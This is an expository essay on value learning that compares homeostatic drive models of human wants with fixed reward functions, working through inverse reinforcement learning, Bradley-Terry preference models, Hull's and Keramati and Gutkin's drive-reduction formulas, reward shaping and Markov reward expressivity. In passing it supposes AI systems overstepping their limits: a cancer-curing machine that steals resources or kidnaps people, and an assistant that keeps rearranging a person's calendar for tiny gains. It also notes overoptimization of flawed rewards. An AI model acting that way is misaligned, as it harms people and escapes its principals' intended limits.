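# Should value learning model human wants as homeostatic drives or as fixed utilities?

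## What value learning assumes about human wants

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that learns what people want and then acts on it, a two-part division that Sotala (2016) makes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. Researchers pursue it because nobody knows how to write the goals down by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the example of a very capable machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that task rules out stealing resors or kidnapping people to experiment on. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much, because the machine is still searching for the highest score and will take the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. Programmers cannot write down a rule for what a cat looks like in a video either, but they can train a system on labelled examples, and Soares suggests a similarly indirect approach to values.

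In most value learning work, the system learns a function that assigns a number to what happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes current practice as modelling human preferences with "a single, static reward function", which the AI system then learns to optimize. Many human wants do not look static. A hungry person wants food, stops wanting it after eating, and wants it again by evening. Physiologists explain this pattern by homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and energy near a workable level. A value learner could model human wants the same way, as needs with a level that counts as enough. Whether it should is a hard question, partly because the standard approach has real advantages.

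### Rewards and how to infer them

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone who makes one choice after another in a partly random world. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives the payoff for that action in that state, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which makes later payoffs count for less. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The decision maker looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that makes the expected total as large as possible:

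$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Both economists and machine learning researchers mostly use the stationary version, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their survey of the two fields. In that version neither $r$ nor $p$ carries a date. This buys a great deal. The value $V(s)$ of being in a state, meaning the best expected total from there on, satisfies Bellman's equation,

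$$V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

and the equation has exactly one solution. From it follows a single rule that is right today and equally right next year.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, collects reward and adjusts its behaviour. The reward is obvious in chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a formula for the reward in clearing a table or scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers the reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captures how travellers trade traffic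 against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. More generally, for any function $h$ of the state, adding $\beta\sum_{s'} h(s')p(s'|s,a)-h(s)$ to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust stress that two rewards that fit the record equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes, which is just when one wants a learned reward to be useful. Researchers need further assumptions to choose among the candidates, such as a known form for the reward or a known payoff for one of the actions. As part of the formalism, they usually also assume that the person's reward function stayed the same throughout the record.

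### Rewards from comparisons

Developers of chatbots rely more on judgments than on demonstrations. A reward model is a learned function that predicts human ratings or choices, and developers use it to train or steer an AI system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

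The bridge between rewards and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal reward each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore identify rewards only relative to one another. This matters for wants that fade, because a comparison can show that someone likes soup better than salad but not whether they would rather have neither.

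The reward in this formula depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who is judging or what condition they are in. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference, particularly because annotators differ. Researchers have several remedies for those differences, including reward models with separate parameters for each annotator. But such a model still assigns an answer the same reward whether the annotator judges it before or after lunch.

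### What "fixed" means and why it is convenient

Here, a *fixed reward* is a reward function of the outside situation and the action that does not change over time or with the person's condition. It can depend on what is in the fridge or the time of day, but not on how hungry the person is. It can also have diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less value but never a negative amount, so a second loaf on the shelf is worth less than the first.

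Assuming a fixed reward is convenient partly because a learner can pool observations from every hour as evidence about the same function. It also simplifies computation, since Bellman's equation and the algorithms built on it apply directly. And a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a list of what the person did in each state, which was one of Ng and Russell's original reasons for wanting to infer it.

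Assuming a fixed reward also has a less technical advantage, which is that nobody has to decide which of a person's conflicting evaluations counts. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption and replace the single reward with a family of them, one for each "cognitive state" of the person. That state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If her earlier and later rewards recommend different policies, "optimal" has no meaning until somebody decides which evaluation counts.

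Hunger is a less troubling case than Alice's. A person who is full after lunch has not changed their values, and would probably make the same plan for the day's meals whether hungry or full. Treating every passing want as a change of values would therefore be a mistake, and would raise all the ethical problems that such changes bring. But a method that ignores the person's condition will also make daily mistakes about hunger.

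### Noon and one o'clock

Suppose a household assistant offers a person a sandwich at noon, and the person eats it. At one o'clock the assistant offers an identical sandwich in the same kitchen, and the person refuses. What should the assistant learn about the person's wants?

The simplest fixed reward has one number for eating and one for declining. When the assistant fits these numbers to one acceptance and one refusal using the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting difference between them is zero. It infers that the person is indifferent to food and predicts a 50% chance that they will accept it at noon tomorrow. A month of the same pattern only makes the assistant more confident in that prediction.

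An obvious fix is to include the time of day in the situation, but this fails when the person's schedule changes. The learned reward is now high for food at noon and low for food at one, which fits the record perfectly and is still a fixed reward. If a meeting runs late and the person comes into the kitchen at one without having eaten, the assistant leaves the sandwich in the fridge because the learned reward for food at that hour is low.

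Economists have a more general way to handle choices that vary while the visible situation stays the same. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the observer cannot see part of the person's state, so a deterministic choice looks random from outside. Appetite seems to be one such hidden part. To keep computation tractable, however, the standard models draw the hidden part afresh each period, independently of its earlier values given what the observer can see. Appetite is low at one o'clock because of what happened at noon, and a model with independent draws treats that connection as noise.

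The homeostatic account bases reward on the person's *need state*, the current level of each regulated quantity, such as energy, water or company. Each need has a *set point*, the level at which the person has enough. The distance between the current level and the set point is the *drive*, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive. At noon the person's energy was below its set point, and the sandwich restored it. At one the drive was small, so an identical sandwich was worth nothing, or less than nothing if it would have carried the person past comfortable fullness. This loss of value as a need is met, followed by recovery over time, is called *satiation*. The account also explains the late meeting without modification, because the sandwich's value depends on how long the person has gone without food.

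Biology gives some reason to model wants as homeostatic drives. In AI research, an engineer normally supplies the reward function. Homeostatic theories of motivation instead derive reward from the organism's need to keep essential variables within viable bounds, according to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). The clearest evidence in Sotala's paper comes from rats. They normally dislike an intensely salty taste, but when short of salt they both want it and like it, and the wanting appears before they have tasted any salt in their deprived condition. The value of salt changed with the state of the body before the rats could learn from any new experience of salt, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed reward over external situations. But this finding covers one nutrient in one species, and it does not show how far the pattern extends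 from basic bodily needs to other human wants.

Two offers of a sandwich don't establish it for the person in the kitchen either, because the bread may have been stale or the person may have had a call at five past one.

### Two proposals that share a word

In AI alignment, homeostasis can describe either the human or the AI system. The *homeostatic human model* is a value learner's assumption that human wants are drives. A *homeostatic agent* is an AI system whose own goals are designed as drives with set points, so that it too can have enough. An assistant could well combine the two, but neither requires the other.

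The household assistant could model a person's wants as homeostatic drives and still have no limit on its own goal. It would track the person's energy through the day and not offer a sandwich at one o'clock if the person didn't need food. But its goal would be to maximize the total reward it predicts for that person over the coming years, and no amount would be enough. If rearranging the person's calendar would improve the timing of meals by a tiny amount, the assistant would have a reason to do it, and then to look for the next tiny improvement.

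Homeostatic goals can make an assistant moderate, in a way, without giving it any understanding of human hunger. Such an assistant might aim to serve three meals by evening and keep ten days of food in the pantry. It may still treat the person's appetite as random. If it is behind on meals at one o'clock, it makes another sandwich, even if the person has just eaten. Once both targets are met, it stops, even if the person is hungry.

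The literature does not always separate claims about what humans want from claims about how AI agents should behave. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) offers safety tests for AI agents in small simulated grid worlds, some of them built around bounded objectives. The tests concern the behaviour of agents, but part of the case for them is that biology and economics describe human needs and preferences. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) connects the two more closely. It suggests using a person's hedonic response to a behaviour as an indirect measure of the value of repeating it, modelling how that response changes when the behaviour is frequent, and using the model to set safe limits on what an AI system does. Its worked example is making paperclips, after the thought experiment in which a machine with that single goal converts everything it can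 reach into paperclips. A person's response to making paperclips may well fade with repetition, but it takes a separate argument to show that a machine should stop at the point where that response fades.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that humans, like other evolved agents, have no single utility function, and that their competing concerns keep one another from going to extremes. It extends the point to language models for a separate reason, which is that their training texts express a great diversity of goals and values. That reason is open to doubt, but it is at least about the models. Conversely, an agent with set points could pass every test in a grid world without adding anything to what we know about human appetites.

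The choice of human model depends a good deal on whether a learner can infer the need state at all. The household assistant can observe that someone refuses food but not their blood sugar. Many fixed rewards already fit the same behaviour, and adding a hidden level with an unknown set point increases the number of possible explanations. The choice also depends on how many human wants satiate. Food and water clearly do, but it is much less clear that the wants for money, standing among colleagues or the safety of one's children do. If most of what people care about does not fade when met, the drive model may describe the desire for food and drink very well but human wants as a whole poorly.

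Under either proposal, the learned reward will be wrong somewhere, and a system that optimizes it hard enough tends to find those errors, a failure known as overoptimization. A reward that stops increasing at a set point leaves the system less to gain from further optimization. But the set point is also learned or chosen, so it can be wrong too. Whether satiation would then limit the damage or only change where it occurs is an open question.

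## From a bodily need to a reward: the drive-reduction model

Clark Hull, an American psychologist, based a general theory of learning on relief from need in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. Hull defined a need as any departure from the best conditions for survival, whether too little of something or too much, as Gondra (2006) explains in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*. Needs produce drive, and an animal learns a response only if drive falls afterward. A hungry rat learns the turns of a maze because eating at the end reduces its hunger. Drive also multiplies habit, so a full rat that knows the maze has little tendency to run it. According to the encyclopedia article *Hull, Clark L*, Hull saw drive as a general energizer, so hunger could trigger responses the animal had learned when thirsty.

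Hull wavered over what has to decrease to produce a reward. Gondra finds two answers in a single book of Hull's: the need itself, or the sensations that go with it, such as hunger pangs. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, Hull chose the sensations. The difference matters for modelling wants because a meal can end the pangs long before the body has absorbed much of it.

Hull's equations predicted how strongly an animal would respond, but they did not supply a reward that a learner could add up over time and plan for. In 2011, the computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin supplied one in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, which expresses drive reduction as a formula that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. They gave a fuller account in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

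### The formula and a worked meal

Write the need state as a list of numbers $H=(h_1,\dots,h_N)$ and the set point as a matching list $H^*=(h_1^*,\dots,h_N^*)$. The drive is then

$$D(H)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad n>m>1$$

An outcome $K$ changes the need state from $H$ to $H+K$. A sandwich might add two units of energy and no water. Its reward is the fall in drive that it causes:

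$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

The parameters $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive climbs and how the needs affect one another. The formula doesn't provide a common unit for different needs, so someone has to decide how many degrees of body temperature count the same as a given shortage of glucose before adding the two.

To keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses $n=4$ and $m=2$. With a single need, the drive is then the square of the deficit. The table shows the reward for eating two units of energy in four conditions.

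| Condition before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 10 below its set point | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| Energy 4 below its set point | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Energy at its set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Energy and water both 10 below | 141.4 | 118.7 | 22.7 |

The food is the same in every row, but it is worth three times as much to the very hungry person as to the slightly hungry one, and it is mildly unpleasant to someone who has had enough. A person who is equally hungry and thirsty gets less from it than a person who is only hungry, because most of the discomfort remains afterwards.

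### Four properties, and the exponents they need

Keramati and Gutkin derive four properties from this reward. All four can be checked by differentiation, which is worth doing because the published versions of the formula differ.

Write $d_i=h_i^*-h_i$ for the deficit in need $i$, and suppose a food supplies $k$ units of need $j$ without overshooting, so that $k<d_j$. Let $S$ be the sum of the $n$-th powers of the deficits before eating and $S'$ the same sum afterwards. The effect of a larger dose is

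$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial k}=\frac{n}{m}\,(d_j-k)^{n-1}\,S'^{\,1/m-1}>0$$

so more food is better, up to the set point. Beyond it the sign flips. For someone 10 units short in the worked example, $k$ units are worth $20k-k^2$. That reaches its peak of 100 at ten units, is back to zero at twenty, and is −300 at thirty. A reward with ordinary diminishing returns would flatten out but never turn down. Earlier models that simply multiplied the size of a reward by the level of deprivation would not turn down either, and Keramati and Gutkin offer the inverted U as a way to test their model against them.

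The effect of deprivation depends on how the steepness of the drive changes. With the other needs held fixed, let $C$ be the sum of their $n$-th powers. The slope of the drive at a deficit of $x$ is then proportional to

$$g(x)=x^{n-1}(x^n+C)^{1/m-1}$$

and differentiating once more shows that $g$ rises with $x$ whenever $(n/m-1)x^n+(n-1)C$ is positive, which $n>m>1$ guarantees. Each further unit of deficit therefore adds more drive than the one before. It follows that

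$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial d_j}=\frac{n}{m}\left[g(d_j)-g(d_j-k)\right]>0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 r}{\partial k^2}=-\frac{n}{m}\,g'(d_j-k)<0$$

The first inequality means that food is worth more to a hungrier person. The second means that the person is risk-averse. Suppose someone who is 10 units short can have either four units for certain or a coin flip between eight and nothing. The sure meal is worth 64 and the gamble $\tfrac12(96)+\tfrac12(0)=48$, although both supply four units on average. Keramati and Gutkin list deprivation and risk aversion separately, but both effects arise because the drive gets steeper as the deficit grows.

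The last property is competition between needs. Raising the deficit in some other need $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial d_i}=\frac{n}{m}\,d_i^{\,n-1}\left[S^{1/m-1}-S'^{\,1/m-1}\right]<0$$

because eating makes $S'$ smaller than $S$, and the exponent is negative when $m$ is greater than 1. Thirst lowers the value of food. At $m=1$ the two needs stop interacting altogether.

The 2014 paper prints this derivative with the wrong sign, though its text describes the inhibition correctly. The 2011 paper has the right sign but requires $m>n>2$ for the same formula, which must be a mistake. With $n=3$ and $m=6$, the drive for a single need is the square root of the deficit. Two units of food are then worth 0.33 to someone 10 units short and 0.59 to someone 4 units short, so the hungrier person gets less reward from the same meal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review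 by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, swaps the two letters and requires $m>n>1$, which is equivalent to the form used here. Ordinary straight-line distance, with $n=m=2$, is a borderline case because, for a single need, two units of food are worth exactly 2 at any deficit of at least 2 units.

Keramati and Gutkin match each of the four properties to animal experiments, but $n$ and $m$ are free parameters, and other choices of exponents reverse some of the predictions. The matches are evidence for a drive that rises more and more steeply with distance from the set point and combines needs in a particular way. They are weaker evidence that relief is what rewards animals, since a reward unrelated to set points could have some of the same properties.

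### Rewards that arrive before the relief

Food takes hours to restore the body, yet animals learn from a meal almost at once, and food that bypasses the mouth often fails to reward them. Hull's critics stressed these objections. Keramati and Gutkin respond by separating the outcome an animal receives, $K$, from the outcome it expects from taste and smell, $\hat K$. The expected outcome sets the reward, $D(H)-D(H+\hat K)$, while the actual outcome changes the need state. On this account, saccharin is attractive because its sweetness leads the animal to expect energy that never comes.

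Reward and bodily need can come apart here, and the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if the estimate is right on average. Keramati and Gutkin also consider food so tasty that it carries a bonus $T$ on top of any relief:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)+T$$

With a single need and the squared drive of the worked example, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. If $K=2$ and $T=8$, a person at the set point gains 4 from eating instead of losing 4, as they would if their set point were two units higher. The effect is also the same if the person senses their energy as two units lower than it really is. So a value learner that watches someone finish a tub of ice cream could attribute it to taste, a higher set point or a mistaken sense of hunger, and within this model it can't tell them apart by observing one food in one portion size. Different portion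 sizes or different foods might distinguish them, since the shift depends on both $T$ and $K$.

### Why seeking relief keeps the drive low

A reward for relief may look like an odd way to keep someone well. Why not just penalize being in need? With discounting, the two turn out to have the same optimal policies. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, so that the reward at that step is $D_t-D_{t+1}$, and write $\gamma$ for the discount factor, as this literature does (it was $\beta$ in the formulas of the previous section). The discounted total is

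$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

This follows from collecting the terms that contain each $D_t$. The starting drive $D_0$ appears once. Every later drive appears twice, as a loss of $\gamma^{t-1}D_t$ in the step that ends at it and as a gain of $\gamma^tD_t$ in the step that starts from it. The two add up to $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}D_t$. The infinite sums converge as long as the drive stays bounded.

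The learner cannot change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so a policy maximizes total reward exactly when it minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. An animal therefore defends its body by seeking reward, which Keramati and Gutkin take as a definition of physiological rationality.

In the worked example, suppose a person has an energy deficit of 10, and so a drive of 100, and that $\gamma=0.9$. Eating enough to reach the set point immediately gives a reward of 100. Waiting two steps and then eating the same meal gives $0.81\times100=81$. Letting the deficit double to 20 and then eating twice as much gives $-300+0.9\times400=60$. The learner prefers the options in that order, which is also from least hunger to most.

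Now set $\gamma=1$. The three plans earn 100, 100 and 100. Without discounting, the sum over $T$ steps telescopes, meaning that each intermediate drive cancels against itself, and only the ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T$$

Keramati and Gutkin compare this with a walk over hills in which climbing subtracts from the walker's total and descending adds to it. The total depends only on where the walk starts and finishes, not on the route. A person who begins and ends the day equally hungry has a total of zero, whether they ate three meals or fasted until one large meal at midnight. A value learner that added up relief over a day without discounting would rate the two days equally.

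Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future at all, since an animal that didn't would have no reason to avoid dangerous deviations on the way to a good end state. The explanation works only if the reward is a reduction in drive. If the reward were $-D_t$ at every step, the animal would have reason to avoid those deviations even without discounting.

They also state that the result holds for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but their proof covers only the exponential kind. With general weights $w_t$ in place of $\gamma^t$, the same rearrangement gives each later drive a weight of $w_{t-1}-w_t$, the drop in the discount from one step to the next. The learner still minimizes a weighted sum of drives as long as $w_t$ keeps falling. But only exponential discounting makes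 those drops proportional to the discount, so a hyperbolic discounter who seeks relief does not minimize drive with the same hyperbolic weights.

A fixed ending adds another wrinkle. The proof in the 2014 paper considers only paths that finish at the set point. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the identity for an episode that stops after $T$ steps wherever the needs happen to be:

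$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-\gamma^{T-1}D_T-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right)$$

The last drive is not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ it counts a hundred times as heavily as it would if the episode went on, so a learner with a deadline has a strong reason to be satisfied when the episode ends. Metoyer infers from the identity that no policy can collect more than $D_0$, since both subtracted terms are at least zero. The artificial agents in Metoyer's experiments start each episode with three needs at 0.5 and a drive equal to the sum of their squares. Drive reduction can therefore earn them at most 0.75 per episode, even when they have an action that resets all three needs at once.

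The cap holds even for a person who gets hungry again every few hours and eats every time. Growing hunger raises the drive, which the model counts as negative reward, and the reward from each meal offsets that loss.

### The same reward, seen as shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers know a close relative of this reward under another name. Reward shaping means giving a learner extra rewards along the way to speed up its progress, and it can easily backfire by making the extra rewards more attractive than the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

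$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The optimal policy stays the same whatever the potential $\Phi$ is. No other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. Closeness to a goal is a natural choice for $\Phi$, and since a drive is a distance from a goal, its negative can serve as $\Phi$.

So let the potential be minus the drive, with the need state included in $s$. The shaping reward is then $D(H)-\gamma D(H')$, where $H'$ is the need state after the move, and the drive-reduction reward splits into two parts:

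$$D(H)-D(H')=\underbrace{\left[D(H)-\gamma D(H')\right]}_{\text{shaping}}-(1-\gamma)\,D(H')$$

The shaping part cannot affect which policy is best. The rest of the reward is a small penalty for whatever drive is left after each step, and minimizing that penalty is the goal in the theorem. At $\gamma=1$ the penalty disappears and the whole reward is shaping, so it distinguishes between policies only by where they end.

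This ambiguity is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, because the terms that can be added to a reward without changing the optimal behaviour are exactly those of this shaping form. Someone who enjoys relief and someone who dislikes being in need will make the same choices if both act optimally and discount at the same rate. A value learner can therefore predict either person's choices without identifying which reward the person has. It could still misjudge how good a person's day was if it used the learned reward as the measure, because a day of mild, regular hunger would score near zero if relief is rewarded but would be negative throughout if need is penalised.

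Shaping does affect how quickly a learner reaches the optimum. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is. This may be why designers keep using differences in drive as rewards. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards for simulated agents that had to learn continuous motor control, and the difference in drive performed best. Any advantage it has over a plain penalty on drive must come mostly from how the agent learns, because the two rewards have the same optimum.

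In medicine, *medR* (2026) uses Hull's theory to design potential functions for a system that learns critical-care treatment policies from existing data, without experimenting on patients. One of its three drives is the restoration of homeostasis, as a stand-in for survival, and the other two are low uncertainty and low cost. These drives are design tools for reaching a clinical goal, and patients may or may not experience anything like them.

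### Needs that grow back

In Keramati and Gutkin's basic model the need state changes only when an outcome arrives. Left alone at its set point, an agent would be content forever, which is a poor picture of hunger. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the needs drift while the agent does nothing, so that it has to keep acting to stay where it is. They also let time run continuously. The reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling, and an integration by parts takes the place of the rearranged sum:

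$$V=D+\ln(\gamma)\,J$$

Here $V$ is the discounted future reward, $D$ is the present drive and $J$ is the discounted total of future drive. Since $\ln(\gamma)$ is negative, the largest $V$ again goes with the smallest $J$. The change matters for appetite, which depends largely on how much time passes. In the step-by-step version, discounting takes account of the order of actions but not of whether a minute or a day passes between them.

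Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) later simulated the continuous version in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*. They put one agent in a square room with two resources at fixed places and gave it set points of 1 and 2. The agent started low on both resources, and its levels fell further as it wandered. By 6,000 steps it was roughly holding the first resource at its set point, and by 8,000 it was approaching the set point for the second. At 14,000 steps both levels had settled near their set points, and the agent was walking directly from one resource to the other. The room contained no other agents and no chance events, so this is a proof of concept.

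Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, has extended the approach to more complex settings. Yoshida (2018) used a single internal reward to train agents, some with visual input, to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable. The 2025 review lists further systems with camera images, many-jointed bodies and a real robot. In some of them, agents learned to walk without being rewarded for walking, because they had to move to reach food. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, asked whether agents with such rewards also learn how to learn. These results are evidence that drives can train an artificial agent, but they leave open how well drives describe a person.

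### Acting before the need arises

People eat before a long flight and put on a coat before going out. A simple thermostat model of the body cannot account for this, because there is no deficit yet to correct, and Hull's theory also had trouble explaining it. Physiologists call this anticipatory regulation *allostasis*. In one account, the expected demand temporarily moves the set point, so a normal state starts to feel like a deficit and the body corrects for it in advance.

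Keramati and Gutkin get anticipation without moving anything. In an example from their 2011 paper, an animal hears a signal that it will soon be put somewhere cold, where it will lose $l$ degrees. It can shiver beforehand and warm itself by $k$ degrees above normal. Afterwards its temperature returns to normal. Writing the drive as a function of the deviation alone, the discounted reward simplifies to

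$$V(k)=-(1-\gamma)\left[D(k)+\gamma\,D(k-l)\right]$$

Shivering early causes some discomfort now and prevents some later. With the squared drive, the best amount is $k=\gamma l/(1+\gamma)$, which approaches half the expected loss $l$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a drop of two degrees and $\gamma=0.9$, the animal should warm itself by about 0.95 degrees. Because the squared drive climbs steeply, being slightly too warm and then slightly too cold is better than being very cold once. At $\gamma=1$, every amount of shivering gives zero total reward. If the drive were the plain distance from the set point, the animal would do best not to shiver early, so the exponents matter here as well.

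Yoshida and colleagues add that good regulation can mean temporarily moving away from the set point. Needs affect one another through the body, so reducing one deviation may require increasing another. They give the example of fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, the body lets its temperature rise, and the higher temperature helps clear the infection. The total deviation over the whole illness is smaller than if the temperature had stayed normal. When needs are linked, Keramati and Gutkin's claim that discounting favours the shortest path to the set point needs this qualification.

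Anticipation makes it harder for a value learner to infer the need state from behaviour. Someone who eats a large breakfast without being hungry may be expecting to miss lunch. Their set point may also have moved for the morning, as in the first account of allostasis, or it may have undergone a *set-point shift*, a lasting change in the level that counts as enough. If the household assistant mistakes a busy day for a set-point shift, it will keep serving large breakfasts all week. Keramati and Gutkin hold the set point fixed, but suggest that letting it adapt to experience could help explain drug tolerance and obesity.

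## Whether a drive is only a fixed utility over a larger state

The drive formula always gives the same answer for the same deficit, and only the need state that goes into it varies. A sceptic can therefore argue that drives were never an alternative to a fixed utility. Let $x$ be the outside situation together with the action, and let $u$ be the person's need state. The reward is then a function $r(x,u)$ that can stay the same for life, and the drive-reduction reward already has this form. The person in the kitchen has the same utility function at noon and at one o'clock, but is in a different state. Bellman's equation applies to the pair $(x,u)$ just as it applied to $s$.

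The argument applies to much more than hunger. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from a person's preferences over whole histories and assumes the standard rationality axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee that some utility function $U$ represents those preferences. The reward for the latest step can then be $U$ of the history with that step minus $U$ of the history without it. Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for rewards that change. Once someone has chosen a score for a whole sequence of events, a designer can include the full history in the state, give zero reward until the last step, and then give the score as the reward.

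So drives and fixed utilities can express the same things if the state may be as large as one likes. This does not defend the fixed reward defined earlier, because a learner using that reward has no need state $u$ in its model.

### How much of the past the state has to hold

A learner that uses the general construction and treats each complete history as a separate state can never use yesterday's lunch as evidence about today's, because a complete history never repeats. If one of ten events happens each hour, a single day has $10^{24}$ possible histories. By contrast, adding a ten-step energy level to the outside situation multiplies the number of states by only ten. A drive model is useful because it assumes that a few numbers contain everything in the past that matters, and that assumption can be false.

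*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for such a summary to lose nothing. The summary must contain everything in the history that helps predict the current reward and the next observation, given the current action. Energy in the blood might be enough to predict the current reward but not the next observation. If two people have the same blood energy now but one ate ten minutes ago, the one who ate will be less hungry in an hour, so the state must also include the contents of the stomach.

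A fixed utility can represent some wants only if the state includes at least a little history. Suppose a person wants exactly one lunch, at noon or at one, and doesn't mind which, but the learner's state records only the time. Let $a$ be the gain from eating at noon instead of declining, and $b$ the gain from eating at one, both discounted to the morning. Relative to no lunch, eating only at noon is worth $a$, eating only at one is worth $b$, and eating at both is worth $a+b$. One lunch has to be better than none at either hour, so $a$ and $b$ must both be positive. Two lunches are then worth more than one, whatever rewards the learner chooses.

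This is a household version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where the acceptable policies take different actions in two states. A Markov reward depends only on the most recent step, and Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. Another of their examples is "always move the same direction" on a grid. The agent may pick any direction, but its right move then depends on that choice, which its coordinates don't record. Such tasks are not rare. When the team drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, in nearly every setting they tried some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

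According to Bowling and colleagues, a Markov reward requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A to B whatever experience comes first. Satiation breaks this rule, since a person may prefer a sandwich to a rest, but not when they have just had a sandwich. If hunger is added to the record, "eating while hungry" and "eating while full" become different experiences, and the preference no longer reverses.

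For the one-lunch problem, a single bit recording whether the person has eaten since morning is enough. Reward machines are a general device for this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as automata that keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. A crude one for lunch has two internal states, hungry and fed, which already makes it a drive model with two levels. Eating in the hungry state gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to fed. Eating again in the fed state gives a reward of −1, and the machine returns to hungry after several hours without food.

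Using several rewards at once could avoid the need for memory, but only if the assistant can't randomize. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of Markov rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. For lunch, one might require at least one meal on average and at most one meal on average. But an assistant that flips a coin between serving two lunches and none would also meet both requirements. Having the assistant remember lunch seems the better solution.

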